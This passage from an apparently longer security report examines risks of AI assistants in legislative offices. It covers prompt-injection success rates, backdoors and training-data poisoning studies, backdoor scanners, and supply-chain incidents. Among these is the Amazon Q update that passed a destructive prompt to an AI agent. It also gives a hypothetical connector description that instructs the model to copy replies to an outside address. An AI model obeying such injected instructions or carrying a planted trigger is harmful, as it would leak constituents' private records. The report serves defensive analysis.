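| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
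| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, with safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |

The attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in OpenAI's own test, but only by a factor of about three in Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's test allowed 15 attempts, which compresses the differences between models, but this explains only part of the gap. If the attempts in OpenAI's test were independent, at least one of 15 would have succeeded about 44% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% of the time against Astra, which is still a fourteenfold fall. A plausible explanation for the rest is that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so Astra had more training on that style of attack. Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide to attackers whom OpenAI didn't train against.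 But Gray Swan collected its attacks before Astra's release, and an attacker who studied Astra itself might succeed more often.

In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. The result reflects Anthropic's product more than the model alone, because a safety classifier sometimes passes requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead.

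None of the 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in coding succeeded, which is encouraging, but if the attempts were independent, that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. An assistant that reads mail also works in a different setting from one that writes code or operates a screen.

None of these tests used a legislator's mailbox, and a successful attack shows only that the model did what the attacker wanted in the test. Copilot adds its own retrieval, filters and permissions, which may make a real theft harder or, as in EchoLeak, provide the route by which data leaves. An office choosing an AI assistant should ask the vendor which model the assistant uses, because the gap between Astra and GPT-6 Sol is wider than the gap between GPT-6 Sol and the previous generation. It should also ask the vendor to notify it when the model changes.

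### What a thousand hostile messages would do

Suppose that each hostile message has a 0.1% chance of success, about half of Astra's rate in OpenAI's test. If an office receives 1,000 such messages and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.632$$

or about 63%. With 100 messages it would be about 10%, and with 5,000 more than 99%. A defence that stops 99.9% of attacks can therefore still leave an office more likely than not to suffer one.

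Real attempts are not independent, however, because many will be copies. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. If one message design in a thousand works, and works every time, an attacker who sends 1,000 different designs has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who sends 1,000 copies of a single design has a 0.1% chance, but would then succeed 1,000 times. The average number of successes is one in both cases, but sending copies makes losses rarer and much larger.

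The Opus 4.6 results also show that attempts were not independent. If every attempt at the screen-operating test had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts and near certainty long before 200. The rise was probably slower because some situations were easy to attack and others very hard, so repeating a failed attack often achieved little.

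Attackers also learn from failures, which raises their chances over time, but defenders learn as well. If one office reports a hostile message, the House's technical staff can search for it in every mailbox, and the vendor can repair the flaw for all its customers. The 63% figure is therefore a reason to take small percentages seriously, but it is a poor forecast for any particular office.

The other defences also affect how often an attack succeeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all hostile messages get past the mail gateway, Copilot retrieves a fifth of those, the model obeys 1% of the ones it reads, and a tenth of the obeyed instructions succeed in sending data out. One hostile message in 10,000 would then steal data. But multiplying these rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and a skilled attacker writes one message to get past all of them, as EchoLeak's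 discoverers did. Software that blocks every way out protects better than another filter that usually works, because it reduces the last rate to zero.

### Compared with staff who fall for phishing

A risk doesn't have to be zero to be acceptable. Caseworkers fall for phishing, which is fraudulent email that tricks people into giving away passwords or other information, yet no legislature has banned its staff from using email as a result. Some therefore argue that if an assistant is fooled less often than a tired employee, it is odd to demand perfection only of the assistant.

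This is a good objection to anyone who wants to ban connected assistants merely because prompt injection is possible. David C takes a similar position, advising organisations to manage the remaining risk and to avoid language models only where they can't tolerate it. But an office adds an assistant to its existing staff. The caseworker can still fall for phishing after the office installs Copilot, and an attacker can now use a hostile email to fool the assistant as well. The relevant comparison is between a caseworker working alone and the same caseworker with an assistant.

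An attack through an assistant may also be harder to notice than phishing. A phished employee may feel uneasy afterwards and call the help desk, while the user of a compromised assistant may see only a broken image. However, an assistant could reduce the total risk if it warned staff about suspicious messages or spared them from opening dangerous attachments.

A controlled trial could settle much of this. A legislature could set up mailboxes full of invented constituents and divide experienced caseworkers into two groups, one with the assistant and one without. Skilled testers would attack both groups, with equal time to prepare and freedom to adapt their attacks. The organisers would measure how many invented records reached the testers per thousand hostile messages, the size of the worst loss, and how long it took anyone to notice. They would also record how much casework each group finished,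 since a slower office also harms people waiting on a benefit.

If both groups lost about the same number of records, the case for accepting the risk would be strong. If the group with the assistant lost many more, the office could repeat the trial with external images blocked, narrower permissions or an isolating design, and see which change eliminated the difference. The trial would have to include several offices using the same product, because a message that works on one office's assistant may work on hundreds of others the same morning, whereas one employee's mistake usually exposes one account.

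## Tampered models and training data

Prompt injection can steer a model that its developer built honestly. An attacker can also tamper with the model before an office starts using it, in which case filtering incoming mail may not help. A tampered model can affect every office that uses it, not just those that receive a hostile email.

An attacker might hide a harmful program in a model's file, train a backdoor into its parameters, or plant poisoned documents where a developer or an office will collect them as training data. Poisoned documents can also create a backdoor, but planting them doesn't require access to the model.

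### From the developer to the office

A developer collects text and trains a model on it. Some developers keep the parameters on their own or a partner's servers and rent out access, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Other people often alter these models before they reach an office. They may fine-tune a model, merge it with another, or quantise it (round its parameters so that it runs on cheaper machines). They then upload the result to a public repository such as Hugging Face, and a software vendor may build a product on it.

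Matsuoka lists people at each of these stages who could plant a backdoor. The original developer has the most power to do so, because it controls the training, the testing and the records of both.

| Step | Who could change the model | What the office could check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Anyone whose text the developer collects, and contractors who write examples | Very little, since most developers don't publish their data |
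| Training | The developer, a dishonest employee or an intruder | Only how the finished model behaves |
| Alteration | Whoever fine-tunes, merges or quantises it | The published description, if it is honest |
| Distribution | The repository, the cloud host, or someone who breaks into either | The file's fingerprint if the office downloads it, and almost nothing if it rents |
| Product | The vendor, which can also replace the model with another | The contract and the vendor's notices |

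A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one of a model's parameters changes the code. A matching fingerprint shows that the office has the file the publisher released, but that file could already have been compromised before release.

Most legislative staff use models through products such as Copilot and ChatGPT, so they have no model file to check for tampering. They depend on the vendor, which may know little about a model it obtained elsewhere. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warn in a joint report that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

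### Programs hidden in model files

Many older model files use a Python format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model. A computer that loads the file carries out those instructions, which can include starting any program. A file tampered with in this way is ordinary malware, and a scanner can look for the commands that malware needs.

Scanners miss some tampered model files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that would have given an attacker remote control of a computer that loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged neither. The files used an unusual form of compression, and the harmful instructions ran before the loading program reached an error and stopped. ReversingLabs thought the models were more likely a test of the method than an active attack, and Hugging Face removed them within a day of hearing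 about them.

A newer format called safetensors addresses this problem by storing the parameters and their labels but no instructions, so loading a file doesn't run any code from it. An office that hosts its own model can require that format and open new files first on a machine with no network connection. It should also keep the fingerprint of the version it tested. Shopifreaks (2026) mentions a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. An intruder who could replace both a file and its published fingerprint would fool new customers, but not an office that checked the file against its own record.

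### Backdoors in the parameters

Safetensors gives no protection against a backdoor, which consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model. Matsuoka describes a backdoored system as one that follows either of two policies, depending on a trigger. In simplified form, the probability of an action $a$, given everything the system has in front of it, $x$, is

$$p(a\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{malicious}}(a\mid x)&\text{if } T(x)=1\\[2pt] p_{\text{benign}}(a\mid x)&\text{if } T(x)=0\end{cases}$$

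$T(x)$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the model to follow the malicious policy reliably when $T(x) = 1$ and to behave normally the rest of the time so that nobody becomes suspicious.

Matsuoka's examples of triggers include a rare phrase, a date, a combination of ordinary topics, the name of an organisation, and the presence of a particular tool. A model could therefore behave well in a plain chat window but badly once someone connects it to a mailbox.

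The harm a backdoor can do to constituents depends on the assistant's capabilities. A backdoored model that only drafts letters could give the wrong appeal deadline whenever a letter mentioned a certain nationality, but it could not send the letter to anyone. An agent with access to email could send it, and the restrictions that block data from leaving after a prompt injection would be just as useful against a backdoor.

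### How few documents it takes

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to poison it. That would make large models very hard to poison. At 0.1%, a figure from earlier research, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the length used in the newer experiments to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens.

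Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

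They measured the gibberish by its perplexity. If a model gives the $n$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the text's perplexity is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

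The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this didn't protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

The team found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The success of this second attack depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The fine-tuned model still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly different, so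 an ordinary test of its refusals would have found nothing wrong.

These results don't show that 250 web pages could plant a useful backdoor in a current commercial model. Such models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues. Writing gibberish is also easy to learn. A backdoor that searched a mailbox for immigration cases and forwarded them would be much more complicated and might need more examples.

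The poisoned model would also need further training to become an assistant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive it. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. Earlier research is inconclusive. A 2024 study they cite, by Hubinger and colleagues, found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but Hubinger's team had not planted them during the initial training.

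Getting poisoned documents into the training data may be the hardest part of the attack. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, more than the number of documents, because an attacker who could get one poisoned web page in could make it longer. A developer's filters may discard pages of gibberish, but poison that looks like ordinary writing would be harder to filter. The study shows that a larger training set is not a defence in itself.

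### A letter campaign as training data

An attacker's main obstacle is getting text into the training data. An office that fine-tunes a model on its incoming mail removes that obstacle, because anyone can write to it. The House's email-campaign platform handled about 45,000 messages for each member's office in the first half of 2026, so an organised campaign could add 250 letters without raising suspicion.

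The number 250 doesn't apply directly here, however, because the study's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, much longer than most campaign letters. If the total amount of text matters more than the number of documents, a campaign of 300-token letters would need about 1,400 of them, which is still a small campaign. On the other hand, fine-tuning uses less data than initial training, and Souly and colleagues cite an older experiment in which as few as 100 poisoned examples made a model treat arbitrary phrases as negative.

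What an attacker could achieve depends on what the office trains the model to write. If the office trains it to predict the letters themselves, the attacker controls some of the text that the model learns to produce, much as in the main experiment. Copying that attack would probably produce an assistant that writes nonsense whenever a letter contains the trigger, which would be a nuisance, but staff would notice it.

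An office is more likely to train its model on pairs, with a constituent's letter as the input and the staff's reply as the output. In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers controlled both and could pair a question containing the trigger with a harmful answer. A letter writer controls only the letter, and staff would not write a reply that disclosed another constituent's records, however many letters asked for one. The model would therefore have no examples of such disclosures to learn from.

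Mail sorting seems more exposed. Suppose a pressure group wants a legislator to ignore patients of a particular clinic. It sends several hundred angry, repetitive letters that name the clinic, and staff file them under "campaign, no individual reply". The office then fine-tunes a sorting model on its letters and the folders staff chose for them. The model may learn to associate the clinic's name with "no reply", and a patient who later names the clinic when asking for help with an unpaid medical claim may never hear back. Nobody in the office has made a mistake, and the letters contain no instructions for a filter to catch.

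No such attack on a legislature seems to have been publicly reported, and an attacker would have to know that the office was fine-tuning a model and which mail it was using. But the same thing could happen by accident, since real campaigns also repeat names and phrases. A search for suspicious repetition would therefore turn up mostly honest advocacy.

The office still has the advantage of moving second because, as Anthropic points out, a poisoner has to commit to the documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. An office could keep only a few examples from any one campaign, however many letters arrive, and train a drafting model only on text that its own staff wrote. Before using a sorting model, it could insert names and phrases from recent campaigns into ordinary letters and check whether the model sorts them into a different folder. Retrieval with a general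 model, already the better choice for privacy, would avoid training on poisoned letters altogether.

### Finding a backdoor

Testers can easily confirm a backdoor if they know the trigger, but otherwise they have to search for it. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows $200{,}000^3 = 8\times10^{15}$ three-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 250 years. Testers cannot even list the possible triggers this way if the trigger depends on meaning or on several turns of a conversation.

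Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect backdoors without guessing the trigger. In early 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner based on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. Using methods similar to training-data extraction, the scanner makes a model reproduce fragments of those examples, then checks which fragments cause unusual patterns inside the model. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of model, although the researchers had planted those backdoors themselves. The scanner also needs access to a model's parameters, so an agency could use such a tool on an open-weight model it hosts but not on a closed model it rents.

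Access also made the difference in an experiment Anthropic published in 2025. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The model had no trigger, so the experiment did not test whether teams could find backdoors. The teams also knew there was something to find, so an office that tries out a rented assistant for a week is in a worse position than the fourth team.

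Success rates from experiments with backdoor scanners are a poor guide to how many real backdoors a buyer would find, because researchers designed the backdoors in those experiments, and an attacker who knew how a scanner worked could try to train a model that evades it. Matsuoka also warns that testing a model in a chat interface cannot certify its behaviour inside a different system. An office would learn the most by testing the complete assistant, with its tools connected to a mailbox of invented letters, and it would have to repeat the test after each change of model. Even then, a clean result would rule out only the triggers that came up during the test.

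### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Buyers can't inspect a model very well, so many governments judge it by where it comes from. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech (2025) described how federal agencies and states moved to restrict the Chinese developer DeepSeek within weeks of its app becoming the most downloaded in the United States. The blog compared their concerns to those behind the federal rule against telecommunications equipment from Huawei.

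The Department of Homeland Security has since gone further, ordering federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, remove them from their systems, and do the same with other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) describes the order, which is dated 24 July and was published on 20 October. Agencies can ask for exceptions. The order applies to the executive branch, so it doesn't bind the House, the Senate or state agencies, and it exempts national security systems. China objected to the ban, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).

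Restrictions like these address at least three worries: the model's developer might receive the data that people type into it, the model might give slanted answers, or it might contain a hidden trigger. Running an open-weight model on the office's own machines removes only the first worry.

The main concern behind the DHS order to remove DeepSeek appears to be data sent to a foreign server, since EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that the government cited a risk to sensitive information. That concern is reasonable for DeepSeek's own app and online service, but the risk comes more from where the service runs and who operates it than from who trained the model. If a caseworker used DeepSeek's model on an agency's own server, no data would go to DeepSeek unless someone had given the assistant a tool that could contact outside servers.

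**Slanted answers** do come from the model itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives the rates as about 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the slant could not have come from a filter on a server in China.

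A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. American models have a milder form of the same problem. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. Whichever country its assistant comes from, an office could run into this problem when it answers a Chinese-speaking constituent about a relative in detention, though it would hardly matter for a letter in English about a late pension.

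The evidence is thinnest for backdoors activated by hidden triggers. Shopifreaks cites a report by Viola Zhou in the magazine Rest of World that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model by August 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because backdoors are hard to find. If each audit had, for example, a 5% chance of finding an existing backdoor, twenty independent audits would all miss it about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}\approx0.36$).

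The official evaluations don't settle the question either, because a well-hidden trigger would not change their results. The key findings of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation cover hijacking, jailbreaks and slant, but not backdoors. CAISI (2026) tested a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, for capability and cost. The security tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) measure how well the model, made by the company formerly known as Zhipu, resists prompts written by attackers.

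The closest thing to evidence of a sabotaged model concerns Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which writes programs. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when it was told that the customer was a US defence contractor. The customer's identity works like a backdoor trigger, but Alibaba may not have planted it, because a model could pick up such a difference from associations in its training text. The case for sabotage would be stronger if the extra flaws were all of a kind that one attacker could exploit, or if American models showed no similar bias when writing for Chinese customers. An agency that used the code would be less safe whether or not the bias was deliberate.

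### Country of origin as a measure of risk

The best argument for judging a model by its origin is that its developer has more opportunity than anyone else to plant a backdoor, and a government may be able to force the developer to do it. An office can't inspect the model's parameters, but it can find out where the developer is based. An office that already has approved American models also loses little by avoiding Chinese ones. This is a sensible precaution against a rare, deliberate act that tests would probably miss, though an office can learn much less from a model's origin about how that model behaves.

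Models from the same country can differ greatly in how well they resist prompt injection. In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. About nine months later, CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, using simulated email, calendars and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI developed new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

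F5, a security vendor, scored models on their resistance to prompt injection and jailbreaks. Chinese open-weight models scored from about 47 (GLM-5.2) to 81, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93. F5 and CAISI used different attacks and compared different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but an office that relied on only one of them could get the wrong impression of GLM-5.2. F5 concludes that a model's provider is an unreliable guide to this kind of security.

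Origin is also becoming harder to establish. Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that Chinese models rose from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of their use in the American economy is hard to track. Townsend (2026) reports in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* that, according to Cisco researchers, a model's stated country can hide the models it descends from and the behaviour it inherited. A vendor might therefore break the DeepSeek order without knowing it. A rule based on origin would also allow an American model that somebody had poisoned through the public web, where people from any country can publish.

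A ban can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked its forensic work, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Shopifreaks reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2. An office that answers constituents' letters doesn't need a model for forensic work, but the security team protecting it might.

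Just Security proposes applying the same tests to every model, American or foreign, including tests for hijacking, slant and backdoors. This would be fairer and more informative than a list of countries. But the proposal treats the presence of backdoors as measurable, and so far researchers can measure it reliably only for backdoors they planted themselves. Until that changes, an office could ask its vendor who trained the original model, who altered it, and what the fingerprint of each version is. If an honest vendor can't answer, the office at least learns that the vendor knows little about its own product.

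## Compromised plugins, connectors and suppliers

An attacker can steal constituents' letters without attacking the model, by compromising the software that links it to an office's mail and files. This is a supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches an organisation through something it obtained from someone else. Since July 2025, attackers have used a fake connector, a corrupted update, a supplier's stolen credentials and a shared software library.

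### What a token allows

Suppose the caseworker handling Maria Keller's disability claim adds a scheduling connector to an assistant. The mail provider shows a page listing what the connector wants permission to do, such as reading mail and adding calendar entries. The caseworker logs in with a password and a code from a phone, then clicks to accept. The provider issues the connector a token, a string of characters that works as a stored credential. The connector sends the token with every later request, and the provider releases the mail without asking the caseworker to log in again.

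Most such systems follow a standard called OAuth and use two kinds of token. An access token typically lasts about an hour. A refresh token lasts much longer, and the connector uses it to get new access tokens. Giving the connector tokens is safer than giving it a password, because they cover only the permissions on the consent page and the office can cancel them separately.

The mail provider usually can't tell who is sending the token. A thief with a copy can write a small program that requests Keller's letters directly, without the password or the phone, because the caseworker has already passed both checks. The program doesn't go through the model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection wouldn't prevent this. Changing the password may not help either, since some providers leave existing tokens valid.

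The Copilot the House bought searches mail inside Microsoft's own service, so no outside company has to hold an access token for the mail. That changes if someone adds another company's connector or if an aide links a personal AI assistant to a work mailbox.

### A connector that copied every email

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking assistants to other systems. In September 2025 an attacker used one called postmark-mcp to steal email. It was on npm, a public repository of JavaScript software, and let an assistant send messages through the delivery service Postmark. According to Postmark, which had no involvement with the package, the impostor released 15 clean versions and then added code that sent a blind copy of each email to an outside server.

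ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the attacker made the package malicious by changing a single line. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which would have given the attacker only two days to build trust. But The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the package was being downloaded about 1,500 times a week before Koi Security, a security company, reported the attack, which suggests the package was older. The number of victims is unknown. It can't be worked out from the download figures, because one developer can download a package many times and only people who sent email through the altered version were affected.

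Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. Nobody could retrieve the copied messages. If a caseworker's assistant had used this connector to send replies, the attacker would have received every reply, including any medical or financial details. The connector was ordinary malware that added the extra recipient after the model had finished writing, so the assistant's drafts would have looked normal. None of these accounts names a government victim.

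### An update with instructions for an AI agent

Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, has an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension had nearly a million installs when an attacker added malicious code to its public source code on 13 July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, traced the break-in to a token with overly broad permissions in the system that built the extension. The attacker used the token to change the code, and the build system automatically included the change in official version 1.84.0, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025).

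The added code passed a prompt to Amazon's own AI agent, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). The prompt told the agent to delete the user's files, shut down cloud servers and erase stored data, Help Net Security reports. A scanner that looks for destructive commands could miss this, because the prompt was in ordinary language and left the agent to write the commands. The attacker got in because a token wasn't properly restricted, which is an ordinary security failure, but the planned damage relied on an AI agent.

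Amazon replaced the token, removed the code and, according to Help Net Security, issued a clean version two days after the bad one. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so it had changed nothing on customers' systems. A future attacker may test the code first. In a legislature, programmers would be the most exposed to this kind of attack, and their computers often hold keys to the systems that store constituent information.

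### Tokens stolen from a supplier

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to find potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, stored tokens that let Drift read those companies' accounts on other services, particularly Salesforce, which many organisations use for customer records. The Record reported that attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud system and took the tokens. When CyberScoop covered Salesloft's findings, the company had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

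*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers used the tokens between 8 and 18 August. The attackers counted the records in each Salesforce account, requested lists of users with their phone numbers, and ran a query for up to 10,000 support cases. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9 August they also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift.

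A support case is a company's equivalent of a caseworker's file. Government agencies also keep case files in Salesforce, as the NSW Reconstruction Authority did for its flood programme, although nothing connects that agency to the Drift theft. Austin Larsen, one of the Google analysts, said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. The Google team didn't name them, so it is unclear whether they included any government bodies. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the stolen tokens also worked on other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

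Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began. Google later cancelled the email tokens and switched off the connection to Workspace. Salesforce customers could use Salesloft again from 7 September, according to SecurityWeek.

This kind of theft is hard to spot. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack wrote in a June 2025 column, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, that such attackers use the access legitimate users already have instead of writing custom malware. The Drift attackers also deleted their query jobs, but Larsen and colleagues found that the logs survived. An office could check such logs for unusual amounts of data, such as a connector that normally reads 50 cases a day suddenly requesting 10,000.

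The theft did not involve Drift's model, and attackers could have taken tokens from any supplier that stored them. Connected assistants increase the risk mainly by giving offices more reasons to grant tokens.

### A library and the scanner that checked it

LiteLLM is a software library that lets programs send requests to many developers' models in one format. An agency that builds its own assistant might use LiteLLM without knowing it, because other AI tools include it. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes how the added code searched a computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers.

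LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner they used to check their code. The attackers had stolen a Trivy token about three weeks earlier, according to Akamai. On 19 March they used it to attach malicious code to 76 of the 77 version labels on the Trivy component that developers use in automated checks. Anyone who ran that component risked exposing their credentials, which the attackers could use to compromise more software. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy through several other tools to LiteLLM and then, on 27 March, to a library called Telnyx.

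Accounts differ on how long the compromised versions of LiteLLM were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure fits the download count better, because LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute would produce only about 68,000 in 40 minutes, even if all of them were compromised versions.

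LiteLLM replaced its credentials, brought in the security company Mandiant and rebuilt its release process before publishing a clean version at the end of March. It told anyone who had run a compromised version to replace every credential on the affected machine. On a government assistant's server, these could include the key to the database of constituents' letters. A thief with that key could read the letters without going through the assistant.

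The Trivy compromise also reached a government body, the European Commission. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for European Union institutions, has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy. The Commission had received a compromised version through normal updates, and on 19 March the attackers obtained a key to one of its cloud accounts. They created another key to avoid detection and copied data from the service that hosts europa.eu websites. The Commission's security team received the first alerts on 24 March, and the Commission secured the stolen key the next day. On 28 March an extortion group published about 340 gigabytes of the data, which relates to up to 42 of the Commission's internal clients and at least 29 other EU bodies.

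The data included at least 51,992 files related to outgoing email. Most were automated notices with little content, but CERT-EU warns that some bounced messages may contain what a member of the public originally wrote. This part of the campaign came closest to a leak of constituent information, but it did not involve an AI model or assistant.

### Tool descriptions in the context window

A connector can also influence an assistant through the text that describes its tools. The connector's author writes a name, a description and a list of inputs for each tool, which the model needs in order to use it. The assistant's software typically puts all of this text in the context window at the start of a conversation, where it stays whether or not the model uses the tool.

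Suppose an office installs a room-booking connector whose description also contains an instruction to copy an outside address on replies about benefit claims. The caseworker never books a room, but the description is in the model's context whenever it drafts an email. If the model follows the instruction, it will send the copy through the office's legitimate mail connector. The booking connector has no token for the mailbox and never runs, so an investigator would find only the mail connector's activity in the log. This is prompt injection by a supplier, and filtering incoming email would not stop it.

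Matsuoka separates hidden instructions in tools, plugins and similar components from backdoors in a model's parameters, because replacing the model would not remove the instructions. The paper reports that experiments with these instructions have often had high success rates. There seems to be no public case of theft from a government office by this route.

Tool descriptions are easier for an office to check than a model's parameters because a person can read them. But the supplier may change a description after the office approves it, because many connectors run on the supplier's server and resend their descriptions each time the assistant connects. The assistant's software could save the approved text and block the connector if the text changes. It could also load only the tools that a task needs. For example, a caseworker summarising letters does not need a room-booking tool.

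### Which controls would have helped

The table shows whether each control would probably have protected a customer in the four cases.

| Control | postmark-mcp | Amazon Q | Salesloft Drift | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Yes, if the reviewer asked Postmark | No | No | No |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | No | Yes, if Amazon had used them | Partly | Partly |
| Fixed versions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
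| Signed components | Only if the office required Postmark's own signature | No | No | Probably |

An approved list stops staff from installing whatever they find. It offers less protection when attackers compromise a genuine product from a known supplier, but a short list still gives them fewer ways in. Even then, suppliers that share a component such as Trivy can all be compromised through it. Approvals also need reviewing as new flaws are disclosed. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed that a malicious project could run commands automatically through the software behind Amazon Q's plugins once the user agreed to trust the project.

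The Trivy compromise is the strongest case for short-lived tokens, because the attackers used the token three weeks after stealing it. A token that expired after a day would have been useless by then. PyPI recommends that developers publish software with short-lived tokens, and both LiteLLM and Telnyx have since adopted this practice. Drift's customers could have lost less if Drift's tokens had given access to sales leads but not support cases. But short-lived tokens offer little protection if the thief also gets the refresh token, and some services offer only coarse permissions, such as access to all mail or none.

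Specifying exact versions keeps software on a release the office has tested until someone decides to change it. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. People using LiteLLM's official packaged version were safe because it specified exact versions of its components. The Trivy attackers put malicious code behind existing version labels, so the office should specify each file's fingerprint as well as its version number.

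Staying on a fixed version can also leave an office without an important security repair. PyPI suggests waiting a few days before installing new releases, with exceptions for urgent repairs. A three-day wait would have avoided the compromised LiteLLM and Amazon Q releases, but waiting works only if somebody else finds the malicious code in that time.

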